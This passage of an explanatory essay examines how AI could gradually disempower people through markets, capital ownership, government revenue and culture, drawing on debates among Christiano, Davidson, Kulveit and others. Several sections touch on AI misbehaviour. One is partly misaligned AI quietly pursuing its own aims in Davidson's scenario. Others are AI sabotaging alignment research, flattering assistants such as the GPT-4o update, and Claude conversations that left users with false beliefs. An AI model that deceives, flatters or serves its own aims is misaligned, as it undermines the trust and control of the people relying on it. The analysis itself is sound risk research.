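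Christiano also argued that it costs very little to keep people in the picture. He compared someone who saves 95% of their income with a world that saves 99% on average. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that person's share will have fallen by about half. The loss is even smaller if wealth simply grows in proportion to saving:

$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99\,-\,1} \approx 0.69$$

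The person keeps about 69% of the original share after enormous growth. If supporting people takes only a few per cent of income, companies that stop doing so gain on their rivals very slowly.

Critch accepted that people would be cheap to support in the long run but worried about the early years. Groups that care only about growth might gain a series of advantages, each too small to alarm a regulator, and others would then copy these groups to keep up. Critch thought such groups might also cooperate more easily, because agreeing to produce more is simpler than agreeing on what makes a good life. Christiano saw no reason they would, since the companies in the story compete for profit and one that gave away its advantages to help the others would lose.

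Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China make up roughly 40% of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry, and they have regulated companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. In his view, honest AI advisers would warn these governments in time, and the governments are few enough to reach a deal. Critch still put the chance of extinction this century at 10% or more from two or more cultures racing to give up control of their technology, and at about 3% at most from a takeover by a single system.

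Christiano's argument implies that markets could help owners stay in control. Shareholders would pay more for AI that returns their money on request, so developers have a reason to build it. But if Critch is right about the board meetings, a shareholder who insists on them when others don't loses money, and the temptation to cancel them grows as AI improves.

### Davidson's case that ownership is enough

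In notes he called very rough, the AI researcher Tom Davidson applied a similar argument to gradual disempowerment as a whole. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) accepts that AI could end wages, but argues that people would still own the capital and that AI could invest it for them at least as skilfully as for anyone else. If AI systems earn no wages of their own, all income would then go to people who own assets.

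Davidson thinks that even if AI systems earned wages, they would have little left to save. Anyone can run more copies of an AI worker by adding computing power, so competition should push its wage down towards the cost of running it, and governments could tax whatever remained. He also doesn't see why competition would lead people to give AI property, since an owner can let AI run a business without any supervision and still keep the profits.

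Davidson makes the same argument about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people will have the money and so will decide what sells. Some will fall for addictive or harmful material, but others will choose things that help them do well, and people will copy them because their success is visible.

He therefore expects power to concentrate rather than everyone to lose it. Capital income would go to the small fraction of people who own substantial assets, and the leaders of a few states and AI companies would keep their positions. Davidson guessed that all people losing power even with alignment solved was about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also rejected the idea that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent and that well-aligned AI might get them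 more of what they want.

Davidson's argument is reassuring only to people who own assets. Someone with no savings, whose work AI has replaced, is in the same position as the landless farmers in Coles and Hammond's model, no matter who owns the land. Davidson does not deny this, but he objects to the claim that the landowners lose control too.

### Kulveit's answers

In a comment replying to Davidson, Jan Kulveit doubted that people could buy a share of everything and live on the income, because it is hard to know what to buy when technology is transforming the economy. Property is also less secure than it seems in countries like Britain and the United States, since it lasts only as long as the state enforces it.

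Davidson answered that AI could choose the investments, as venture capitalists do for their clients now, and that property already depends entirely on the state. Davidson asked why that dependence would matter more if people had no wages. A commenter answered well in Kulveit's place, saying that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might.

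The same commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public would change this for Anthropic. Another participant replied that AI systems face at least as many legal barriers to investing as people do. The restrictions would therefore shift wealth towards people who are allowed to invest, as Davidson expects.

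Kulveit then argued that owning something in name may give the owner very little control over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but the king now has almost no say. Kulveit thinks the AI systems inside a large organisation would likewise serve the organisation more than the people nominally in charge.

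A critic in the thread objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later kings gave up their remaining powers politely because they had seen what happened to others. The history shows that a title can outlast its power, but it resembles a violent takeover more than a series of profitable handovers. Davidson asked why the people in charge would not see such a change coming and adjust their AI's goals.

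Kulveit thought Davidson had the order wrong on culture, because culture gives people many of the wants they bring to the market. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan have influenced right-wing politics on Twitter in the United States. Kulveit said these accounts had even affected the thinking of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson replied that people would own the AI that makes culture, and that these ideas had probably reduced Musk's influence, so others had little reason to adopt them.

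Another commenter was more hopeful, because AI could let every side produce good writing easily. Louis XVI's courtiers read Voltaire, who was hostile to them, because hardly anyone on their own side was as witty. With AI, if 1% of good writing argued for human interests and was as engaging as the rest, people could choose to read it.

Users gave above-average ratings to Claude conversations that had left them with false beliefs. This is a reason for caution here, because people may choose material that is bad for them even when honest material is just as easy to find. However, ratings of a chat assistant are only indirect evidence about a whole culture.

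Much of the exchange again depended on what counts as aligned AI. Kulveit said his argument still holds even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson said he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment if AI were that good. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that solving alignment might not be enough, because competition could stop companies from using aligned AI if it performed worse.

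### Capital that nobody controls

A small calculation shows how people could lose their lead even if their property rights held. Suppose that no person controls 1% of the world's capital, perhaps because automated companies own one another. These companies reinvest everything they earn. People control the other 99% and spend 4% of their wealth each year. Both kinds of capital earn 10% a year, so the companies' capital grows by 10% and people's by 6%. The two are equal after $t$ years, where

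$$0.01 \times 1.10^{\,t} = 0.99 \times 1.06^{\,t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.10/1.06)} \approx 124$$

By then people are about 1,370 times richer than at the start. They would have lost ownership of half of all capital even though their wealth never fell in any year, so they would be disempowered in relative terms while living very comfortably. The shift would also be easy to overlook, since the companies' share is still only about 9% after 62 years.

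The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Years until the shares are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 124 |
| People spend 2% of their wealth a year instead of 4% | 250 |
| Companies that nobody controls start with 10% of capital | 59 |
| Their capital earns 12% a year and people's still earns 10% | 83 |
| People also lose control of 1% of their wealth each year | 37 |
| Taxes or other payments take 4% of the companies' capital each year | Never |

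The original case depends entirely on people spending while the companies do not. This supports Christiano, because ordinary spending alone takes more than a century to matter. A tax that people could collect and keep would prevent the change.

A steady loss of control matters much more than the 1% at the start. If people began with all the capital but lost control of 1% of it every year, the shares would still be equal in under 40 years. Kulveit worries about this kind of loss, in which people become owners in name only. People might not record the loss, since the accounts would still list them as the owners.

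Faster growth does not by itself bring the date closer. If both kinds of capital earned 30% and people still spent 4% of their wealth, the shares would become equal after 147 years. If people instead kept spending the same fraction of their returns, 40% in the original example, it would take 47 years.

The example also treats people as a single owner, though a person who starts with no capital still has none at the end. It therefore cannot show how power is divided among people, which is Davidson's main concern.

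### What AI can legally own in 2026

Some US states bar AI systems from owning capital outright, which would be the simplest way for capital to escape people's control. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or passed laws declaring that AI cannot have legal personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in five other states in June. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

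Ohio's pending H.B. 469 would forbid AI systems to own property, hold a leadership position in a business or bear liability, according to the *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* written for the state legislature (Strohacker, 2025). The user or developer would be responsible for harm the AI caused. Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants courts to be able to blame a person "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

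This kind of liability gives owners a financial reason to know what their companies' AI is doing. It works best when one company has clearly caused the harm, but in Critch's story no single company uses up the water, so each could blame the others.

A ban on AI ownership does not stop AI from running a company that owns things. A company is a legal person and can hold land, patents and shares in other companies, even if the law denies personhood to AI. Ohio's bill would also require people at the top, but directors could meet that requirement while approving whatever their software recommended. The directors in Critch's story are human throughout, and Christiano's misled investors are human too.

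Software can also control money without any legal right to it. Alexander imagined a ride-sharing program that takes payment in digital currency, keeps a small fee and uses it to pay anyone who supplies computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but there would be no company to close. A pool of capital that no person controls might begin this way, though the program would still have trouble buying a factory or suing a supplier.

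Davidson would also want a person to own any company that AI runs, at least until there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. He thought that AI trained to make money and given the right to own property and lobby governments would have bad incentives. But The Regulatory Review argues that the state laws are premature, because nobody knows whether AI might one day deserve moral consideration. Legislatures could also repeal these laws, so the protections last only as long as voters or politicians support them.

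### Bidding for the same electricity

People could also be worse off without losing any property, if growing companies outbid them for land or energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Suppose a region can generate 100 units of electricity. Households spend $60 on it and AI-run companies spend $40, so each unit costs $1 and households get 60 units. Some years later, households spend $120 and the companies spend $540 on the same 100 units. Each unit now costs $6.60, so households get about 18 units, less than a third of what they got before, even though they spend twice as much.

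High prices would encourage someone to build power stations. If the region could generate 1,000 units, the price would fall to 66 cents and households would get about 182 units, three times as many as at the start. So markets might correct a shortage of electricity, given time and somewhere to build, but they cannot do much about a shortage of land near a city.

The effect on households also depends on whether they own the power stations. If they do, they earn income from the companies' bids and can choose whether to use the electricity or sell it, whereas households that own nothing only pay the higher price. The outcome could be efficient in either case, as in Coles and Hammond's economy.

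Davidson argues that if AI systems can't save, they won't have money to spend on their own ends, and companies will buy electricity only to make things that people ultimately want. A commenter objected that the same logic would have protected monkeys from early humans, who also lived close to subsistence. Davidson answered that nobody designed the human economy to serve monkeys, whereas the AI economy would serve the people who own it. His answer holds as long as the owners direct what the companies make.

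### AI that keeps most of the value for itself

Davidson also tried to make the most convincing case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for particular customers. The AI in this scenario did not try to seize power, but it was not fully aligned and spent some of its effort on its own aims when it could get away with it.

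People use these AI systems anyway, because anyone who refuses falls behind those who use them. Eventually, more than 99% of what an AI system produces might go towards its own aims, but its owner would still do better with the remainder than a competitor who refuses to use one. In terms of the earlier calculation, people lose control of much more than 1% of their capital every year.

Davidson thinks people might adopt beliefs that make this feel acceptable. They could decide that AI deserves the resources, or stop caring about anything more than 20 years away. They might also prefer AI that tells them all is well. A minority would see the problem and keep investing, but they would have to use the same AI to keep their share. They would also start fewer AI companies than people without those doubts.

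Leaders might fail to agree on a remedy even if they recognised the danger. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to cooperate, and few would expect to die or become poor if they did nothing. Each country would also need to know that the others' AI would keep to a deal. A country's own AI would have to check this by inspecting a rival's training data and code, but the rival would fear that this AI was spying, so somebody would have to inspect it first.

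Davidson found this coherent but unlikely, because it requires AI to stay partly aligned for years while millions of capable AIs could be researching alignment. If those AIs were reasonably well aligned, they should make each generation better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the research, and the danger would then be a more familiar kind of AI takeover. Shulman had argued similarly, in reply to Christiano's post, that people with fairly aligned AI would use it to undo much of the manipulation Christiano described.

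In another version, researchers solve alignment but companies do not sell aligned AI. Truthful AI might criticise the company that made it or tell customers things they don't want to hear, so a company could earn more by selling a more flattering system. The company might then deny to its own staff that anything was wrong, and even its owners would have no honest adviser. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected, but he still did not think it a large risk, because customers can check many of an AI system's answers and a company's employees would want the truth for themselves.

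Trial users preferred OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, but other users recognised the flattery within days, so the case gives some support to both sides. Customers would find it much harder to recognise bad advice about who will control their savings in 30 years.

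## Governments that live on AI profits

Only a government could carry out several of the remedies for harms that markets don't correct, such as taxing firms for each task they automate, making every company keep its reviewers in practice, or ordering all AI developers to slow down together. These remedies depend on governments still acting for their citizens once AI does most of the work. A government might have less reason to do so if AI companies funded it instead of workers.

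Political scientists have studied a similar problem in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens. Some rentier states look after their people well, but many do not.

### Oil money and democracy

Most governments have needed their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations.

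A ruler with another source of money can skip much of this. In the nineteenth century, Peru earned large sums from guano, seabird droppings used as fertiliser. The sociologist Miguel Centeno described in 1997 how the government abolished other taxes, borrowed heavily and put off modernising its finances. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI revenue with oil revenue.

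In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. He found tentative support for three explanations. Low taxes and generous spending may weaken demands for representation, oil money can pay for repression, and growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, call the study a landmark. Much of the research since also links oil to weak government institutions, civil conflict and slower growth.

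Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons may confuse the effects of oil with other differences between countries. A badly governed country may depend on oil because it never developed other industries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over much longer periods and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

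Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that these long periods hid a change in who got the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then gained control of it, and oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely only after that. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on how much of the money reaches the government, not just on how much oil a country has.

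Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and is still a strong democracy. By 2025 its oil fund held over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had a capable civil service and an active press when it found oil.

A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. The criticism is fair, but there is evidence from more countries. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

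Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, which is encouraging for rich democracies that expect one from AI. But most Norwegian adults still work, and their government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so Norway's example doesn't show what would happen if citizens' work lost its value.

A government can also provide for people without giving them any say. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the wealth. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Omanis were much better off, but they depended on a ruler they could not vote out, which is fairly close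 to relative disempowerment.

### Replacing oil with AI

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to replace workers would give every government a rentier state's incentives. Governments would depend on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, so they would earn little by educating people or keeping them healthy. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on company profits made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

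Suppose a year of school costs a government $15,000 and raises the pupil's later earnings by $5,000 a year for 40 years. If the government takes 30% of the gain in tax and discounts future money by 3% a year from the time the pupil starts work, the extra tax is worth about $34,700. If AI reduces the gain to $1,000 a year, the extra tax is worth only about $6,900. A government that cared only about revenue would stop paying for the schooling once the gain fell below about $2,160 a year.

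Few governments care only about revenue. Democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom will never repay the money in tax. Pensioners vote, and so do their children, who might otherwise have to support them. This suggests that people can keep political influence after they stop working. But workers pay for most pensions and expect to draw one later. If hardly anyone worked, pensions would depend on AI companies, which don't expect to draw one.

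AI could also make a government more independent of its citizens than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its offices and police its streets. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police can refuse orders or let a government fall, which limits how badly it can treat the people they come from. AI could do much of their work and might predict and stop protests before they grow. It might also write laws so complicated that citizens could not challenge them without AI's help. Unlike AI, oil will eventually run out, and Drago and Laine point out that this gives oil states a reason to develop other industries and their people's skills.

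AI contributes little to government revenue so far. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, argues that favourable tax rules help to pay for the AI boom in the United States, and that job losses would shrink the tax base further. AI profits may also be harder to tax than oil, because a company can move its profits abroad but not an oil field. A government could therefore lose much of the tax that workers pay without collecting enough from AI to replace it. Its problem would then be a shortage of money rather than independence from its citizens.

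Ramzanali sets out 34 options for raising more money, without recommending any one of them. They include public ownership and taxes on windfall profits, data centres' electricity, and tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Another option is taxing labour and capital equally, which would remove a reason to replace people with machines.

Taxing AI could solve the shortage of money but make a country more like a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution may only shift the burden from the economy to the state. People who no longer earn wages would depend on the government for income, while the government would depend less on them. The invented figures below illustrate how far this balance of dependence could move.

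| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of government revenue that people could withhold by not working | 85% | 15% |
| Share of household income that the government could withhold | 10% | 80% |

A general strike would seriously threaten a government that lives on taxes from workers, but would only be a nuisance to one that lives on AI profits. Taxing purchases would not restore the old balance of power, because people who live on state payments would be returning some of the government's own money.

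The form of redistribution also matters. A legislature can let a benefit lose value by not raising it with prices, but it would have to act deliberately to take away shares that people already own. Private ownership still depends on the state to enforce it, but it may give people more warning of a loss and a clearer legal case against it.

### Myerson on the jobs that support democracy

Democracy could weaken even if governments kept taxing workers as before. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) divides jobs into two groups that became easy to tell apart during the covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" receive information, apply their knowledge to it and send out more information, so they could work from home. "Caretakers" look after something in a particular place, so they had to go out.

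Networkers seemed the luckier group in 2020, but AI may threaten their jobs more. Much of what they receive and produce is already digital, so developers can train AI on it. Myerson contrasts this with nineteenth-century technology, when motors replaced human muscle but electric communication carried information quickly over long distances and made human brains more useful. In the twentieth century, far more people worked in the networks that run large organisations, and this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend by letting fewer people direct larger organisations.

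The connection is plausible but hard to prove, because countries that gained a large middle class usually also grew richer and better educated. If AI caused much of the shortfall in American white-collar jobs, that shortfall could be an early sign of the reversal Myerson describes.

Workers could also lose influence without losing their jobs. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects the AI boom to slow wage growth but probably not to cause mass unemployment. Data centres use a great deal of capital and employ very few people, and they are drawing investment away from housing and manufacturing. Krugman warns that shifting income from labour to capital could challenge democracy. But he writes that workers' share of income was falling rapidly before the boom, whereas Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that it had been stable for over a century. If Krugman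 is right, a falling share alone would not show that AI is disempowering people.

Myerson suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, because people and firms may otherwise invest less in human skills. The subsidies would matter most in places where so many jobs disappear that children grow up without working adults to imitate.

This requires a government to spend more on education just when it earns less from doing so, as in the school example. Voters would probably have to insist on it for reasons other than economic growth, such as wanting citizens to be able to judge what their government does.

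Myerson also thinks stronger local foundations could help political institutions withstand the concentration of power. Caretaking jobs may help, since AI may be slower to replace them and they give people a stake in a particular place. Myerson considers how to encourage higher safety standards even without formal regulation, and thinks the countries that adopt AI first need to be the most cautious.

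### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Most of the measures would restrict construction in some way. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The AI industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

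These votes show that people can still resist AI companies when they notice a harm and have a direct way to stop it. Residents can see a data centre, get an electricity bill every month and know which company to blame. A gradual loss of influence has no such visible signs and no obvious company to blame. People might learn years later that their employer, council and bank had all stopped needing their cooperation, and they would have no single project to vote against.

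Voters do sometimes respond to a loss of influence even when it costs them no money. In Lord Ashcroft's poll on the day of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, nearly half of those who voted to leave said their main reason was the principle that decisions about Britain should be taken in Britain. Many of them had heard warnings that leaving would make them poorer. But they could vote to leave a specific institution. No single institution is taking influence away from people through AI, and no vote could remove AI from every part of the economy.

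It is hard to tell how much of the opposition to data centres is about AI. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* interprets the midterm elections as a sign of growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley's vision of the future. Some people may have voted against data centres because they could not vote on automation.

A developer could partly test why residents oppose its data centre by offering to lower their bills and supply its own water. If the opposition disappeared, it was probably about bills and water. The company would have fixed its neighbours' complaints and kept its data centre, much as the hopeful argument predicts, but the AI it ran would still be replacing workers elsewhere.

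Even a successful vote may do little to slow automation, because the company can build in another town. If enough places refuse, computing power will become more expensive and firms may automate less. But a single town has little reason to consider this, since the jobs it would help protect are mostly elsewhere.

### Money and policy in Washington

The AI industry is also trying to influence elections. In August 2025, donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set up a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours light national rules over separate laws in each state. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The industry is divided, although both sides get their money from the growth of AI.

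This spending did not prevent local votes against data centres, but it may have more influence over technical rules. Companies generally find it easier to shape rules that get little public attention than to win a vote on a local building project. Most of the rules that would affect gradual disempowerment, such as how the tax system treats labour and capital, are technical.

Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same.

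Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

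President Donald Trump has been less consistent about AI's risks than about competition. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

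Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, argues that the administration has taken this stance from the start, when it reversed previous president Joe Biden's executive order on AI and progress on testing AI models. Kornbluh campaigns for stronger controls, but the president's remarks about China do suggest that governments, like companies, fear falling behind if they alone hold back.

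These federal proposals mostly concern dangerous AI systems. A pause would slow automation while it lasted, but it would leave open how people could keep their influence over a government that no longer needed their taxes.

### Whether people can afford to wait

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that people can leave much of this problem until later. Once an AI takeover or a coup by people who control AI becomes obvious, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents would resist any attempt. Gradual disempowerment happens more slowly, so people could see how it works in practice and use powerful AI to help them respond. Work done now may therefore be worth less than work done then. This resembles Shlegeris's argument about takeoff speeds, except that voters and governments, as well as companies, would fix the problems.

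Davidson adds that if everyone stood to lose everything, they would all have an extremely strong reason to act. A few countries and AI companies would dominate, so few leaders would have to agree. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so if one broke an agreement, the others could punish that by refusing to cooperate next time.

Waiting to pass a law that protects people's influence may allow time to design a better one, but it may also leave voters less able to get it passed. Suppose such a law has a 30% chance of passing today and, because nobody understands the problem well, only a 40% chance of working if it passes. Its overall chance of success is 12%. In ten years, research with AI might raise the chance that it works to 90%, so waiting would be better if the law still had more than about a 13% chance of passing. But if AI had weakened voters so much that this chance fell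 to 5%, the overall chance of success would be only 4.5%.

The main reason to expect such a fall is that people would lose bargaining power. Brynjolfsson (2022) warned that as machines become better substitutes for human labour, workers lose economic and political bargaining power and become more dependent on those who control the technology. The government might not need people's work or consent, and people who could once strike or withhold taxes would have to rely mostly on votes and protests.

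Davidson accepts that governments would have less reason to put citizens first if citizens' work had no economic value. But he expects those at the top to keep their own power, as he does in his argument about ownership.

This weakens the case for waiting. People have the strongest shared reason to respond if everyone is losing power, but Davidson considers that unlikely. He thinks it more likely that a few leaders will gain power while most people lose it. In that case, the people best able to fix the problem may not want to, so ordinary citizens would have a good reason to act while the government still needs them.

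### How losses in one area could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence parts of society have on one another can spread harm as easily as it can correct it. Voters can make a government regulate companies, but a company can also use its money to change laws, and a government can use its power to change what people believe. Attempts to protect one area can also put more strain on another. If a government starts policing harmful AI-made culture, for example, it gains power over what its citizens learn about the government itself.

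A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* thought that economic effects like these were too weak and slow to deserve priority. The commenter argued that if people lost control without misaligned AI, the cause would more likely be a coup, propaganda or lobbying. The essay's defenders answered that coups and lobbying become easier once people no longer matter to the economy, and that slow pressures can take effect suddenly in a crisis. Industrialisation had for decades been changing what made a state strong, but the two world wars forced many governments to reorganise within a few years.

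If this is right, gradual disempowerment may give less warning than Davidson expects. A government might keep people in many jobs for years because replacing them would be unpopular, then hand most of those jobs to AI during a war. Voters would see the change but have little time to understand it or organise against it.

### The resistance that gradual scenarios leave out

Another criticism of Kulveit and colleagues' account, made in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that the decline is too smooth because the feedback in their scenario only ever makes things worse. Kulveit and colleagues say little about people who notice what is happening, organise and force a change of course. In England, textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to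 win protection from AI.

Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be stronger than these early revolts, because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. They could form a movement against AI, while people whose jobs depend on AI companies formed a rival group to defend it. If the public blames AI for layoffs, the political effect may be much the same whether or not AI caused them. A slow or hidden harm could therefore provoke a reaction before anyone had properly traced its cause.

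Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity", meaning an upheaval that people cause because they expect transformative AI. It could happen before such AI arrives. Resistance could win protections for workers, but it could also lead to violence or prompt the government to suppress it with AI.

Both sides could accept that losses reinforce one another and still disagree about how strong the resistance would be. Suppose that each point of influence people lose in one area costs them $g$ further points elsewhere, and that resistance wins back $b$ points. If this continues, an initial loss of one point eventually becomes

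$$\frac{1}{1-(g-b)}$$

as long as $g-b$ is between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 0.9 and nobody resists, the total loss is 10 points. If resistance wins back 0.3, the total is only 2.5. With $g$ at 1.1 and no resistance, the losses would grow without limit, but the same resistance would hold them to 5 points. Nobody has measured either number, and influence may not come in points at all. But the example shows why leaving out resistance could change a forecast a great deal.

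The historical cases are only partly reassuring. Jedlička acknowledges that early machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. British workers won much of their later influence through unions and votes, at a time when employers still needed their labour. The writers' strike also worked because studios needed scripts. If AI could supply acceptable scripts, $b$ would fall as automation advanced, even if people grew angrier. This is why Kulveit and colleagues so strongly emphasise AI taking over work and policing, although they do not show how quickly this would weaken resistance.

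Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and may be better able to absorb job losses, while the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI. Different results in different countries would give people examples to copy and mistakes to avoid. But China also shows that a government can control AI without giving its citizens influence.

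Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that protect their citizens' influence will fall behind. The most powerful economies could be in countries where people have the least say. They recommend taxing AI revenue to support human participation, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and making democracy faster and more representative. They also suggest AI delegates that represent individuals. Davidson also thinks everyone could have an AI representing their political interests, though people would need to know that it was really working for them.

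Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit prevents, the more companies gain by evading it. They think lasting protection will need international coordination, which requires governments to resist the competitive pressures they face.
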